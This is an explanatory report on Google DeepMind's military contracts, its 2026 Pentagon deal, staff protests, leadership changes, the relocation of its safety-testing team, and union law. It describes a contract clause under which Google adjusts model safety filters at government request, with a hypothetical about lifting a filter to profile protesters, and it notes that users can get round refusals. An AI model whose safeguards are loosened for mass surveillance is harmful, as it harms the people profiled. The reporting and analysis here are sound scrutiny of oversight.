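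Pichai did not specify how anyone would hold Google to the principles, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. But later in 2018 Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would comply with its principles. The Pentagon found other suppliers for Maven, including the data company Palantir and later Anthropic.

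### The pledge against autonomous weapons

In July 2018 DeepMind made a separate promise in its own name by signing a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, wrote the pledge. Its announcement named DeepMind and Hassabis among the signatories (Future of Life Institute, 2018). According to WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons*, Legg, Suleyman and Google's Jeff Dean also signed.

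Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. The pledge covered fewer weapons than the AI Principles but was stricter about them. A company that never built a weapon could still break the pledge by supporting someone who did, and there was no exception for cases where the benefits outweighed the risks.

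DeepMind gave up little by signing the pledge in 2018, when it sold nothing to armies. The signatories had no way to enforce the pledge against each other, and DeepMind's signature did not bind its parent company. Once Google's cloud division was choosing the customers for the lab's models, the people who had signed needed the division's cooperation to keep their word.

### The letter of May 2024

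Project Nimbus, Google's $1.2 billion contract with Israel, made the conflict between the lab and the cloud division public. TIME magazine reported in April 2024 that Google was selling cloud computing and AI services to Israel's defence ministry under the contract. On 16 May nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees, about 5 per cent of its staff, signed a letter to the lab's leaders. They wrote that work with armed forces and weapons manufacturers went against the lab's mission and the AI Principles, and that they were not taking a position on any particular conflict.

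The signatories asked for three things:

- an investigation into claims that armed forces and weapons makers were using Google Cloud
- an end to military users' access to DeepMind's technology
- a new body to prevent such use in future

Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, replied at a staff meeting in June that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers were legally bound by Google's terms of service. Her reply did not answer the complaint, which was about what Google sold to armed forces, not what the lab designed for them. Several Google workers told TIME that the company had limited insight into how governments used its cloud, so it might be unable to tell whether a customer was breaking those terms.

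Google said that Nimbus was not directed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". One signatory found the statement too vague to mean anything. Four people with knowledge of the matter said that by August Google had met none of the three demands. One DeepMind employee had told TIME in April that military sales were not "really our decision any more". The letter's main result was Ibrahim's spoken assurance, and within eight months Google had deleted the written rule it was based on.

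### The rewrite of February 2025

Google replaced its *AI Principles* on 4 February 2025. The new version has three headings, on innovation, responsible development and collaboration, and no list of applications that Google will not pursue.

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No AI for weapons mainly meant to injure people | No ban |
| Surveillance | No AI for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No ban |
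| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Oversight and due diligence meant to "align with" those principles |
| Benefits and risks | Proceed where likely benefits substantially exceed foreseeable risks | Nearly the same test |
| Human control | AI subject to "appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |

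Google had weighed benefits against risks since 2018, but its bans on weapons and surveillance had applied regardless of the result. Without them, Google could approve a weapons project if its executives thought it would do more good than harm.

Hassabis and James Manyika explained the change in Google's blog post *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research subject into a general-purpose technology, and that governments and international bodies had since published standards. They also pointed to worldwide competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies that shared democratic values should work with governments to protect people and support national security.

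The post did not mention that Google had removed the bans. Senator Markey's office criticised this omission in a letter and called the new language vague. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International also condemned the change. Fortune (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration, though the timing alone doesn't establish a motive.

In a later interview, Hassabis said that "nothing's changed about our principles", which Turner considers impossible to reconcile with the post. The remark is defensible only if Hassabis meant the general test of weighing benefits against risks, since any employee who had relied on the ban on weapons no longer had it.

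### The Pentagon's demand and the first responses

By the end of 2025 the US military was using Gemini for unclassified work through GenAI.mil, a platform for all its personnel. The Pentagon also wanted AI for classified networks, and in early 2026 it pressed suppliers to permit any lawful use.

Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, refused to lift its restrictions on using its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon argued that a private vendor should not decide how the armed forces used something they had bought. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. Mondaq's *Federal Court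 Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* gives this history.

Anthropic was defending two specific limits and its right to set them, and did not object to military work in general. During the dispute, it entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

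OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's wording. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its contract protected the same two limits and that it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) reports that some customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. It also reports that Sam Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

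OECD's *Google Negotiates Pentagon Deal for Gemini AI with Safeguards* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports, describes Google as pushing in mid-April for terms that banned domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. If the summary is right, Google sought these bans less than two weeks before it signed a contract that did not include them.

### The contract of 27 April 2026

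On Monday 27 April, Google signed a deal that allowed the Pentagon to use Google's models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The Information reported the deal within hours. Google described it as an extension of an agreement from the previous November.

Three provisions matter most. The first is a statement that Google's models are not meant, and "should not be used", for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". The second gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". In the third, Google agrees to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

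Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, explained in Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* why the first provision does not bind the Pentagon. A contract normally creates a duty with "shall not" or "will not". "Should not" only expresses Google's preference that the Pentagon avoid these uses, so the Pentagon could go ahead without breaching the contract.

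The qualifying words weaken the statement further. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports a point made by Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University: "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person approves each strike after the target is chosen and before the order to fire. The word "domestic" also excludes surveillance of people abroad, including in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters.

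The requirement that a use be lawful doesn't close these gaps. US agencies can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which legal experts told Nolan could amount to mass surveillance. Suppose analysts asked Gemini to combine purchased location records with social media posts to profile thousands of protesters, and a safety filter blocked the request. If the work was lawful, the Pentagon could ask Google to adjust the filter, and on Bullock's reading Google would have to do it.

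Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Nolan that Google's terms looked "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's. Bullock agreed that OpenAI seemed to have won at least some contractual protection against domestic surveillance. But he warned that OpenAI had published less of its contract, and that other clauses could undermine the protection.

Google has repeated that it opposes the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight". IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal* reports that the Pentagon has said it will not use AI for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic spying, whereas The Decoder reports that the Pentagon has not ruled out fully autonomous weapons. Either way, a later defence secretary could change the policy without breaking the contract. Because the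 work is classified, Google might never learn of the change, and the change would be unlikely to cause public embarrassment.

A Google DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan that models like Gemini were still too slow and large to run inside a weapon such as a drone. The researcher was more worried about precedent, because the same terms might later apply to far more capable systems.

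### Alex Turner's campaign

Turner says he spent months trying to prevent the contract. The executives he criticises have not published their own accounts.

Turner began in January 2026, after federal officers shot two people dead. Google sold cloud services to parts of the Department of Homeland Security, which employed the officers, and he wanted Google to stop. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic the next month, he turned to the military negotiations. He did not think a mass protest would work, so he hoped to persuade Dean, Google's chief scientist, whom he thought the company could not risk losing.

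Turner organised a petition asking Dean to fight for limits on military use. In his newsletter, turntrout, he says more than 250 people signed, all from Google DeepMind, while Transformer reports "over 100". The lower figure may come from an earlier stage of the petition. Turner also asked Dean to sign a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Dean signed it, breaking publicly with Google's silence on the case.

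Turner and Dean had lunch in March. Turner brought a 25-page proposal with contract language that would bind a military customer, and a plan for a review body that Dean would head. Google Cloud would have held two of the body's seven seats, and the body could have delayed a contract by at most ten days. Turner says experts in military and surveillance law praised the proposal. Dean did not take up the idea of leading the body.

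On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Some of their junior colleagues looked at it and seemed enthusiastic, but Turner never received an assessment from the senior staff. He learned from a group chat at 11.45 at night that Google had signed. He left the company on 9 June and did not join another lab.

Turner writes that senior managers kept telling him that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not accept such terms. Other staff had received the same reassurances. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told Bloomberg that the company had encouraged employees to trust its leadership, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Managers may have believed what they said, but their promise was only spoken, and the decision was Pichai's.

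Turner is less convincing when he infers that Dean never threatened to resign. He reasons that a threat would have produced at least one binding term. But Google might have preferred losing Dean to fighting the government, or the Pentagon might have refused any binding term. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his own proposal, and says Google should then have walked away. Dean left Google in August 2026, and no public statement connects his departure with the contract.

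Turner has a better case on the 2018 pledge. He argues that Hassabis, Dean and the other signatories should have explained how the contract was consistent with it, renounced it or resigned. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used Gemini in an autonomous weapon, so it is not certain that they have broken the pledge. But they promised not to support the use of such weapons, and their employer has given up the means of finding out whether it is supporting that use.

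### The staff letter and the loss of leverage

On the day Google signed, hundreds of employees published a letter to Pichai. Many worked at Google DeepMind, and more than 20 were directors or vice-presidents. They asked him to refuse all classified work, because Google could not otherwise know whether its models were contributing to serious harm. Their request went further than Turner's proposal, which would have allowed classified contracts with enforceable limits.

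Reports of the number of signatures differ mainly because people kept signing. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reported more than 560 when the letter came out, and other outlets soon reported more than 600. By early May the letter had about a thousand, according to the researcher who spoke to Nolan. Some confusion also arises because Google's staff have signed more than one petition on military work.

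| Date | Signatures | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | About 4,000 at Google | Cancel Project Maven | Google did not renew the contract |
| May 2024 | Nearly 200 at Google DeepMind | End military access to the lab's technology | None of the demands met three months later |
| Early 2026 | More than 900 at Google | Support Anthropic's limits | Google signed without binding limits |
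| Early 2026 | More than 250 at Google DeepMind, by Turner's count | Ask Dean to oppose a deal without limits | Dean backed Anthropic in court, and Google signed |
| April 2026 | From 560 to about 1,000 at Google | Refuse all classified work | Google signed the same day |

Many employees did not hear about the contract from Google. In an internal newsletter that day, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that the company supported an emerging consensus on "lawful use of AI", but he did not mention a deal. A later memo told staff that Google "proudly" worked with the US military. The researcher who spoke to Nolan said some colleagues did not know there was a letter to sign.

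Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told the journalist Beatrice Nolan that the company had learned from that protest. It shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. Layoffs across the industry had also made people more afraid for their jobs. In 2024 Google had fired more than two dozen employees who protested against Project Nimbus.

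The contract hurt morale among at least some of the lab's researchers. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, wrote publicly that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to work there and wondered how he was supposed to do his job that day. The unnamed researcher described long-standing pride in "doing AI for good" and fear that improvements to Gemini would now help harm people. The people who spoke out were probably angrier than most, but a thousand signatures, some from senior managers, suggest that the concern went beyond a few activists. Liguori and Kirsch resigned later in the year.

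### Google's defence

Google's case for military work begins with Hassabis and Manyika's 2025 argument that democracies need capable AI for defence if authoritarian governments are going to use it, and that companies that care about safety are better suppliers than those that do not. After signing its deal with the Pentagon, Google said it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had agreed to provide AI on similar terms.

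This is a reasonable argument for working with the Pentagon, but not for unenforceable limits. Google could have supplied Gemini for intelligence translation or missile defence while prohibiting the two uses it says it opposes.

Google also says it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and AI Principles, and there is some evidence that these reviews can stop a project. The company had entered the same drone contest as Anthropic, which sought a system to turn a commander's spoken words, such as "left", into instructions for a drone swarm. Google's entry was among the successful submissions, but on 11 February 2026 the company told the government it was withdrawing. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records cited in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

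Google's official reason was a lack of resources, and a spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work "where our models are most effective", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. Ethics probably played a part, based on the records, but they do not show that it was decisive. Google therefore seems to have refused some weapons work even after the rewrite.

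But the reviewers of the drone bid knew what the Pentagon wanted to build, so they could compare its likely benefits and harms, as the 2025 principles require. A contract for any lawful purpose on a classified network doesn't specify a use for them to assess, and Google has no right to veto a use it later objects to.

The government's treatment of Anthropic gave Google another reason to sign. Google had much more to lose than a $200 million contract if the Pentagon told its contractors to stop dealing with it. But the threat had weakened by late April, because Judge Rita Lin in California had granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March, finding that it was likely to win its case. In August she ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless" and retaliation for the company's public criticism.

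On 25 September an appeals court in Washington then ruled 2–1 against Anthropic in a separate case, over a designation made under a different rule. The ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed. Google had largely removed that risk for itself in April by agreeing to adjust its filters on request.

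## The reorganisation of Google DeepMind in August 2026

Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026, a little over three months after Google signed the Pentagon contract. Google did not replace him. The following month, Google moved the staff who assessed the risks of the lab's models into its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy.

### New jobs and reporting lines

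In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He would also do more at Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet drug-discovery company he runs. Kavukcuoglu took charge of Google DeepMind as senior vice-president. He oversees Gemini model development, frontier research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and developer tools.

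| | Before 5 August 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the lab | Hassabis, chief executive, in London | Kavukcuoglu, senior vice-president, in Mountain View |
| The head's superior | Pichai | Pichai |
| Kavukcuoglu's superiors | Hassabis, for his work as the lab's chief technology officer, and Pichai, for his work as Google's chief AI architect | Pichai |
| Hassabis's part in the lab's work | He ran it | He advises the people who run it |

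The head of the lab already reported to Pichai, and that did not change. But Kavukcuoglu, who used to report to both Pichai and Hassabis, now reports only to Pichai. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, considers this Kavukcuoglu's real promotion. As chief executive, Hassabis could overrule him on how to divide the lab's effort between Gemini and science, and now only Pichai can.

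A company's chair usually leads a board that can dismiss the chief executive. But Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, and neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned a board for it. Both said Hassabis would advise on its work. Unless he has powers that Google has not announced, he can no longer stop a project or a release on his own authority.

Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reports that some employees saw the choice of a senior vice-president instead of a chief executive as a further loss of influence for the lab. One engineer told Nolan that it was a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend." The title alone is weak evidence of this, since Kavukcuoglu may have as much say over hiring and budgets as Hassabis had. Google told Nolan that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. DeepMind had offered a similar assurance of "operational autonomy" in 2021, and Google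 can withdraw this one just as easily.

The change also reduced Google's dependence on Hassabis, which had been an informal protection since the 2014 sale. Google accepted unusual terms in that sale because it could not risk losing him. By August 2026 it had someone else in place to run Gemini, so his resignation would hurt Google's reputation more than its operations.

### The departures of Dean and Jumper

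Minutes after staff learned that Hassabis was stepping down as CEO, news broke that Jeff Dean was leaving Google after 27 years. Google told Axios that the two moves were unconnected. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dean founded Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, with his colleagues Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le.

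Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a type of American company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as the shareholders' profit. Dean told the New York Times that outside a public company, the team could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply computing power.

The arrangement looks a little like the partial spin-out that DeepMind's leaders once proposed, with Google providing money and computers to a lab it does not run. But Google had much less to give up this time, because it kept Gemini. Discovery Loop's independence will depend on how large Alphabet's stake is and on the terms under which the lab buys computing power.

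Dean had few direct reports and did not run a major division, according to Albergotti, so his departure probably disrupted daily work less than one would expect given his fame. The loss to Gemini's leadership was more serious, since Kavukcuoglu is, by Constantin's count, the only co-lead still at Google.

Alex Turner had based much of his campaign against the Pentagon contract on the belief that Google could not risk losing Dean. Google then let Dean leave on friendly terms and invested in his company. Google might have feared an angry resignation over military work far more than it feared this departure, but Turner may have overestimated how much it would give up to keep Dean.

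John Jumper, Hassabis's fellow Nobel laureate and the lab's best-known scientist after him, had left for Anthropic in June, the same week that Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had also worked on AlphaFold in London, followed Jumper to Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that people were leaving the lab for reasons such as higher pay and frustration at falling behind, but Jumper's reasons may have been different. The August reorganisation cannot have caused his departure, since he left two months earlier.

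Alphabet's shares fell by between 4 and 5 per cent on the day of the announcements. Investors learned about Hassabis and Dean at almost the same time, so the fall does not indicate how much they valued either man.

### Why Hassabis stepped back

People close to Hassabis say the change was his choice. Two of them told Albergotti that it had been at least a year in the making and that Hassabis got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. Albergotti, who interviewed him in June, found him uninterested in talking about Google's AI products. Hassabis wrote to staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to influence what happened next.

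He had already begun that work. In July he proposed that the AI industry regulate itself through an American-led body modelled on FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, and he discussed the idea with politicians in several countries. His biographer, Mallaby, said the reorganisation only confirmed an existing division of work, according to Zhao (2026), who summarised Bloomberg's reporting for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn. The Information also said the news meant little, because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the lab day to day.

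Other observers linked the change to Google's technical problems. Google had promised the much-delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but by August it had released only smaller models. Albergotti estimated that Google was about six months behind the leaders in coding. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, told Nolan that Google's best available model also trailed those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and at least one Chinese lab in overall performance.

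An engineer told Nolan that Google had concentrated on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals worked on coding. The systems that could code turned out to be useful well beyond programming, since they could also organise files or draft documents for people who had never written code. A colleague said that when something goes badly wrong, Google usually responds with "a huge reorg" that sets new priorities and reallocates computing power.

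Google also had a financial reason to hurry. Its spending on data centres and other equipment had pushed its free cash flow, the money left after investment, below zero for the first time since it went public in 2004. Pichai told staff that the lab was "super focused on the areas where we need to improve", but Google did not attribute the change of leadership to the delays.

A plausible reason for replacing Hassabis with Kavukcuoglu is that Google wanted one person to make decisions about Gemini without sharing authority with a chief executive whose main interests lay elsewhere. The delays explain the choice less well, because Kavukcuoglu had been the lab's chief technology officer throughout, and oversight of Gemini had moved to California with him the year before. Google probably wouldn't have promoted him if it had wanted to punish whoever was responsible for the late model. Dan Shipper,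 who runs the AI subscription service Every, argued that Hassabis cared more about long-term research such as world models (systems that learn how an environment behaves) than about the coding tools Google needed to compete. Jungco, in *Google Overhauls AI Leadership as Hassabis Steps Aside, Dean Leaves*, cites a Reuters report that some leaders of Google's cloud business welcomed the new appointment.

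Constantin reports that Hassabis had earlier demanded more control over products, and got it, after a Google image generator failed in 2024. The Gemini app joined his lab that October. Over the following two years he handed over much of what he had gained, whether by choice or not.

Three engineers told Nolan that the reorganisation transferred power from London to Mountain View. One said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. The Greek news site insider.gr, summarising the Financial Times, said the aim was to turn a London research culture into a business built on AI products. It also said that Sergey Brin, who works with Kavukcuoglu in California, was gaining influence.

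Google denied that power was shifting. It said that Hassabis and much of the lab's leadership would stay in London, and Hassabis told staff he would work from the lab's new offices there. These statements suggest that Google intends to keep a large lab in London, but the person who now makes the decisions works about 6,000 miles away.

These explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest. Hassabis probably chose to give up daily management, since nobody has produced evidence that Google forced him out. Google then gave the job to someone who already worked beside its product leaders, when it could have appointed a new chief executive in London. Commercial pressure explains that decision better than Hassabis's own wishes do.

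### What staff said about morale

The most detailed account of morale comes from three current employees and one former employee, who spoke anonymously to Nolan that month. The lab had roughly 4,000 staff in 2024, judging by the share who signed that year's letter on military work. Four people cannot represent a workforce of that size, and unhappy people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. The four accounts are more useful for explaining why some staff were unhappy than for estimating how many were.

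All four said technical problems and the need to catch up for a second time in under five years had hurt morale. One engineer had told Nolan that long weeks were exhausting people. Google had offered some staff large bonuses and shares to stay, but employees said this did not solve burnout.

The reorganisation added uncertainty about the lab's future. The news shocked staff in London, who wondered whether Hassabis had been promoted or demoted. An engineer familiar with the reaction said that colleagues were "very mixed" about it, and that some expected Hassabis to leave the company eventually. Many were upset at losing both him and "some of the separation from Alphabet and identity as DeepMind". *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several engineers feared the end of a longstanding firewall between the lab and its parent company.

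Yet some of the same small group complained that Hassabis had been absent. One engineer had never seen him walk around the Gemini area of the office, whereas Brin was "incredibly hands-on". The former employee called him "known but not seen". Google replied that he was often in the London office, worked both London and California hours, and regularly visited Mountain View.

The two complaints are compatible, since staff could find Hassabis a distant manager and still value him as someone senior enough to resist Google on their behalf. His departure from the post may have reduced their confidence in the lab's independence even if he had rarely used his influence to defend it.

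Acquisition explains the discontent over DeepMind's loss of separation from Google better than it explains the discontent over 60-hour weeks and a late model. Engineers at an independent company may also have those complaints. The Pentagon contract also angered some employees, although Nolan writes that many had barely noticed it.

### How Google had arranged its responsibility teams before

Google had reorganised the staff who work on AI risks at least twice before September 2026. Its Responsible Innovation team (RESIN) was the company's main internal watchdog on AI ethics. By January 2024 the team was part of Google's compliance office, inside global affairs, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. That month its founder, Jen Gennai, left her post as its leader, and Google split the team of about 30.

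A Google spokesperson said a tenth of the team would stay where they were and the rest would join trust and safety, the group that fights abuse of Google's services, according to Wired. Both groups were part of global affairs, so everyone remained in the division. The spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details. Some employees doubted that Google could keep its promise to develop AI responsibly.

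Three months later, Pichai moved other staff in the opposite direction, transferring the Responsible AI teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He said the changes would clarify who was accountable at each stage and help people working on models and products share information. He was also putting more money into testing by trust and safety teams.

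| Date | Staff | Moved from | Moved to | Google's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | About 27 of RESIN's 30 people | Compliance office, in global affairs | Trust and safety, also in global affairs | The work would continue in a stronger form |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams | Google Research | Google DeepMind | They would be closer to where Google builds its models |
| September 2026 | Responsibility team of about 90 | Google DeepMind | Global affairs | Google's responsibility teams would be closer together |

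After these changes, some risk assessors worked beside the model developers and others worked in a central department covering all of Google's products. Assessors who work beside the developers hear about a new model early but may find it hard to delay their colleagues' release. Those in a central department have less stake in any one launch date but may learn about problems too late to fix them.

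### The responsibility team's move to global affairs

The Wall Street Journal reported the September move in late August, after seeing an internal email and messages between employees. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* summarises the newspaper's main findings. The team of about 90 tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how people interacted with chatbots, including the psychological effects.

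Testers try to establish whether a model could substantially help someone planning an attack with these weapons. They might ask it to correct a failed laboratory procedure, for example, and then have a specialist judge whether the answer would work. A refusal does not rule this out, because a user may find a way around it. Testers therefore want versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and they need developers to tell them what has changed since the last version. In a job advertisement for this kind of work, Google DeepMind asks engineers to run tests before releases, work with model developers and explain the results to decision-makers.

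Team members feared they would have less access to the work of Gemini's developers and so might not know which questions to ask. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that staff were worried about detecting cybersecurity threats in new models. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in Google DeepMind, but the company refused.

Late access could make Google's Frontier Safety Framework less reliable. In the earlier invented example, an alert at 45 per cent gave enough warning before the danger level of 60, because scores rose by at most 15 points between tests. If testers received new versions half as often, scores could rise by 30 points between tests at the same rate of progress. A version that scored 44 would trigger no alert, and the next one tested might score 74. To keep the same safety margin, Google would have to set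 the alert at 30 per cent or give testers new versions as often as before.

The team also worried about its independence. Global affairs lobbies governments for rules that suit Google, and a finding that Gemini could help someone build a weapon might support stricter rules. Global affairs' leaders would then have a reason to dispute the finding or keep it quiet. Even if they did nothing improper, researchers who wanted a larger budget or a promotion might avoid questions that could lead to such findings.

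The team was hardly independent before, however. It belonged to the organisation that built Gemini and was under pressure to release it, and its leaders had their own reasons to dislike unfavourable test results. Moving testers out of a development lab can make them freer to object, as long as their new superiors do not have a stronger interest in the results. An internal audit department reporting directly to Alphabet's board would have been a more convincing choice than a department that also lobbies.

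Google said the reorganisation would bring the teams closer together and so strengthen their "ability to inform safety for our models and products". This is a reasonable argument if the central trust and safety group was still in global affairs, as it had been in 2024. The people responsible for Search or YouTube might then receive a test designed for Gemini sooner. But the argument is about how well the responsibility teams work with each other, and the staff were worried about the teams' distance from the developers, which Pichai had treated as a problem worth solving in 2024.

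The refused transfers are harder to justify on safety grounds. People who believed they needed to work beside the developers now had to accept the move or resign. Google may have wanted to keep the team whole, since it could not do much testing without its most experienced testers, but a lab worried about keeping its researchers might have let at least some of them stay.

### Who still works on safety inside the lab

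Google did not move all of its safety research. The AGI Safety and Alignment Team is the lab's main group working directly on technical ways to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Team members Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team now concentrates more on putting its methods into working products. This work would be hard to do from outside the lab.

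The Shallow Review website's entry on Google DeepMind describes the lab before the move. It lists groups that study the internal workings of models, how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, and the risk of losing control of such systems. Another group was responsible for threat models, dangerous-capability tests and the Frontier Safety Framework. 0dev's *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns* reports that teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security stayed at DeepMind, but it is a machine-written summary and so a weak source.

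The reported split is roughly between research on how a model behaves and assessment of its possible effects on the world. The two overlap, because both the responsibility team and the group that ran the framework tested for dangerous capabilities. It is unclear how Google divided those tests after September. If the framework's testers stayed with the developers, the move was less serious for catastrophic risks than the number of people moved suggests, though it could still affect research on chatbots' psychological effects.

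Who has authority over releases matters at least as much as where the testers work. As of March 2026, Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice-president of responsibility, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. The council had decided whether to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. No public account establishes whether Google changed the council's membership or powers when it moved the responsibility team.

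In July, about six weeks before the move became public, King said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that if a model was reaching a critical capability level and Google lacked suitable protections, "then we would not be launching". She added that no model had reached that level, citing tests that Google ran throughout development.

King's statement went further than the 2025 version of the framework, which allowed Google to consider whether other developers had adopted similar protections. But it was only a spoken assurance by one executive. Google could also keep its word and still release a dangerous model if its testers missed the danger, a risk that worried the staff who opposed the move.

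### The autumn of 2026

Gemini 4, released since then, is among the strongest public models, although the leading labs have stronger unreleased ones. Google's recovery is good for Kavukcuoglu, but it is weak evidence that the reorganisation worked, because Google had said it was already training Gemini 4 before August, when Hassabis was still chief executive, and Kavukcuoglu had overseen the Gemini models before his promotion. The model's success does count against predictions that Google's AI effort would collapse without Hassabis and Dean, such as former Google engineer Rohan Anil's comment that "it's so over" on the day of the announcement.

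Senior staff kept leaving. Jasjit Sekhon, a statistician who had become the lab's chief strategy officer in March, left for Anthropic in November, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. Anthropic was about to list its shares, which gave recruits a financial reason to join. IT Home also cites Zeki Data's finding that 21 per cent of those who left Google DeepMind over the past year went to Meta, more than went to OpenAI and nearly as many as went to Anthropic. This suggests that many of them were not looking for a more cautious employer or trying to get away from large technology firms.

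A smaller number left because they objected to the uses of their work. Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori resigned in October and publicly criticised Google's military contracts. Liguori told the BBC that colleagues were afraid of retaliation if they spoke out, according to IBTimes UK. Google said it had dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation.

It is too early to tell whether moving the responsibility team has weakened safety testing. A late or incomplete model card would be a warning sign, but publishing a complete one on time would not prove that testing is as rigorous as before. The testers are best placed to judge, but their contracts and Google's confidentiality rules limit what they can tell outsiders.

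## Resignations, gag clauses and the union campaign, May to December 2026

Petitions had failed to stop Google's contract with the Pentagon, and Alex Turner, who had campaigned against it from inside the lab, resigned in June. In May, some of his colleagues in London had asked Google to recognise a trade union, which no leading AI lab had done before.

### How union recognition works in Britain

Anyone in Britain can join a union, but an employer has to bargain with one only after recognising it for a particular group of staff, the bargaining unit. Most recognition is voluntary. If an employer refuses, the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 gives the union a way to compel it:

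1. The union writes to the employer and describes the bargaining unit. The employer has ten working days to accept, refuse or offer to negotiate.
2. If the employer offers to negotiate, the two sides have another 20 working days, which they can extend. They can ask the Advisory, Conciliation and Arbitration Service (Acas), a public body, for help, but Acas cannot impose a settlement.
3. If they fail to agree, the union applies to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), which rules on such disputes. The CAC checks that at least 10 per cent of the unit are union members, and settles any disagreement over who belongs in the unit.
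4. The staff in the unit vote, unless most of them are already members and the CAC sees no need for a ballot.
5. If the union wins, the employer must bargain with it over pay, hours and holiday.

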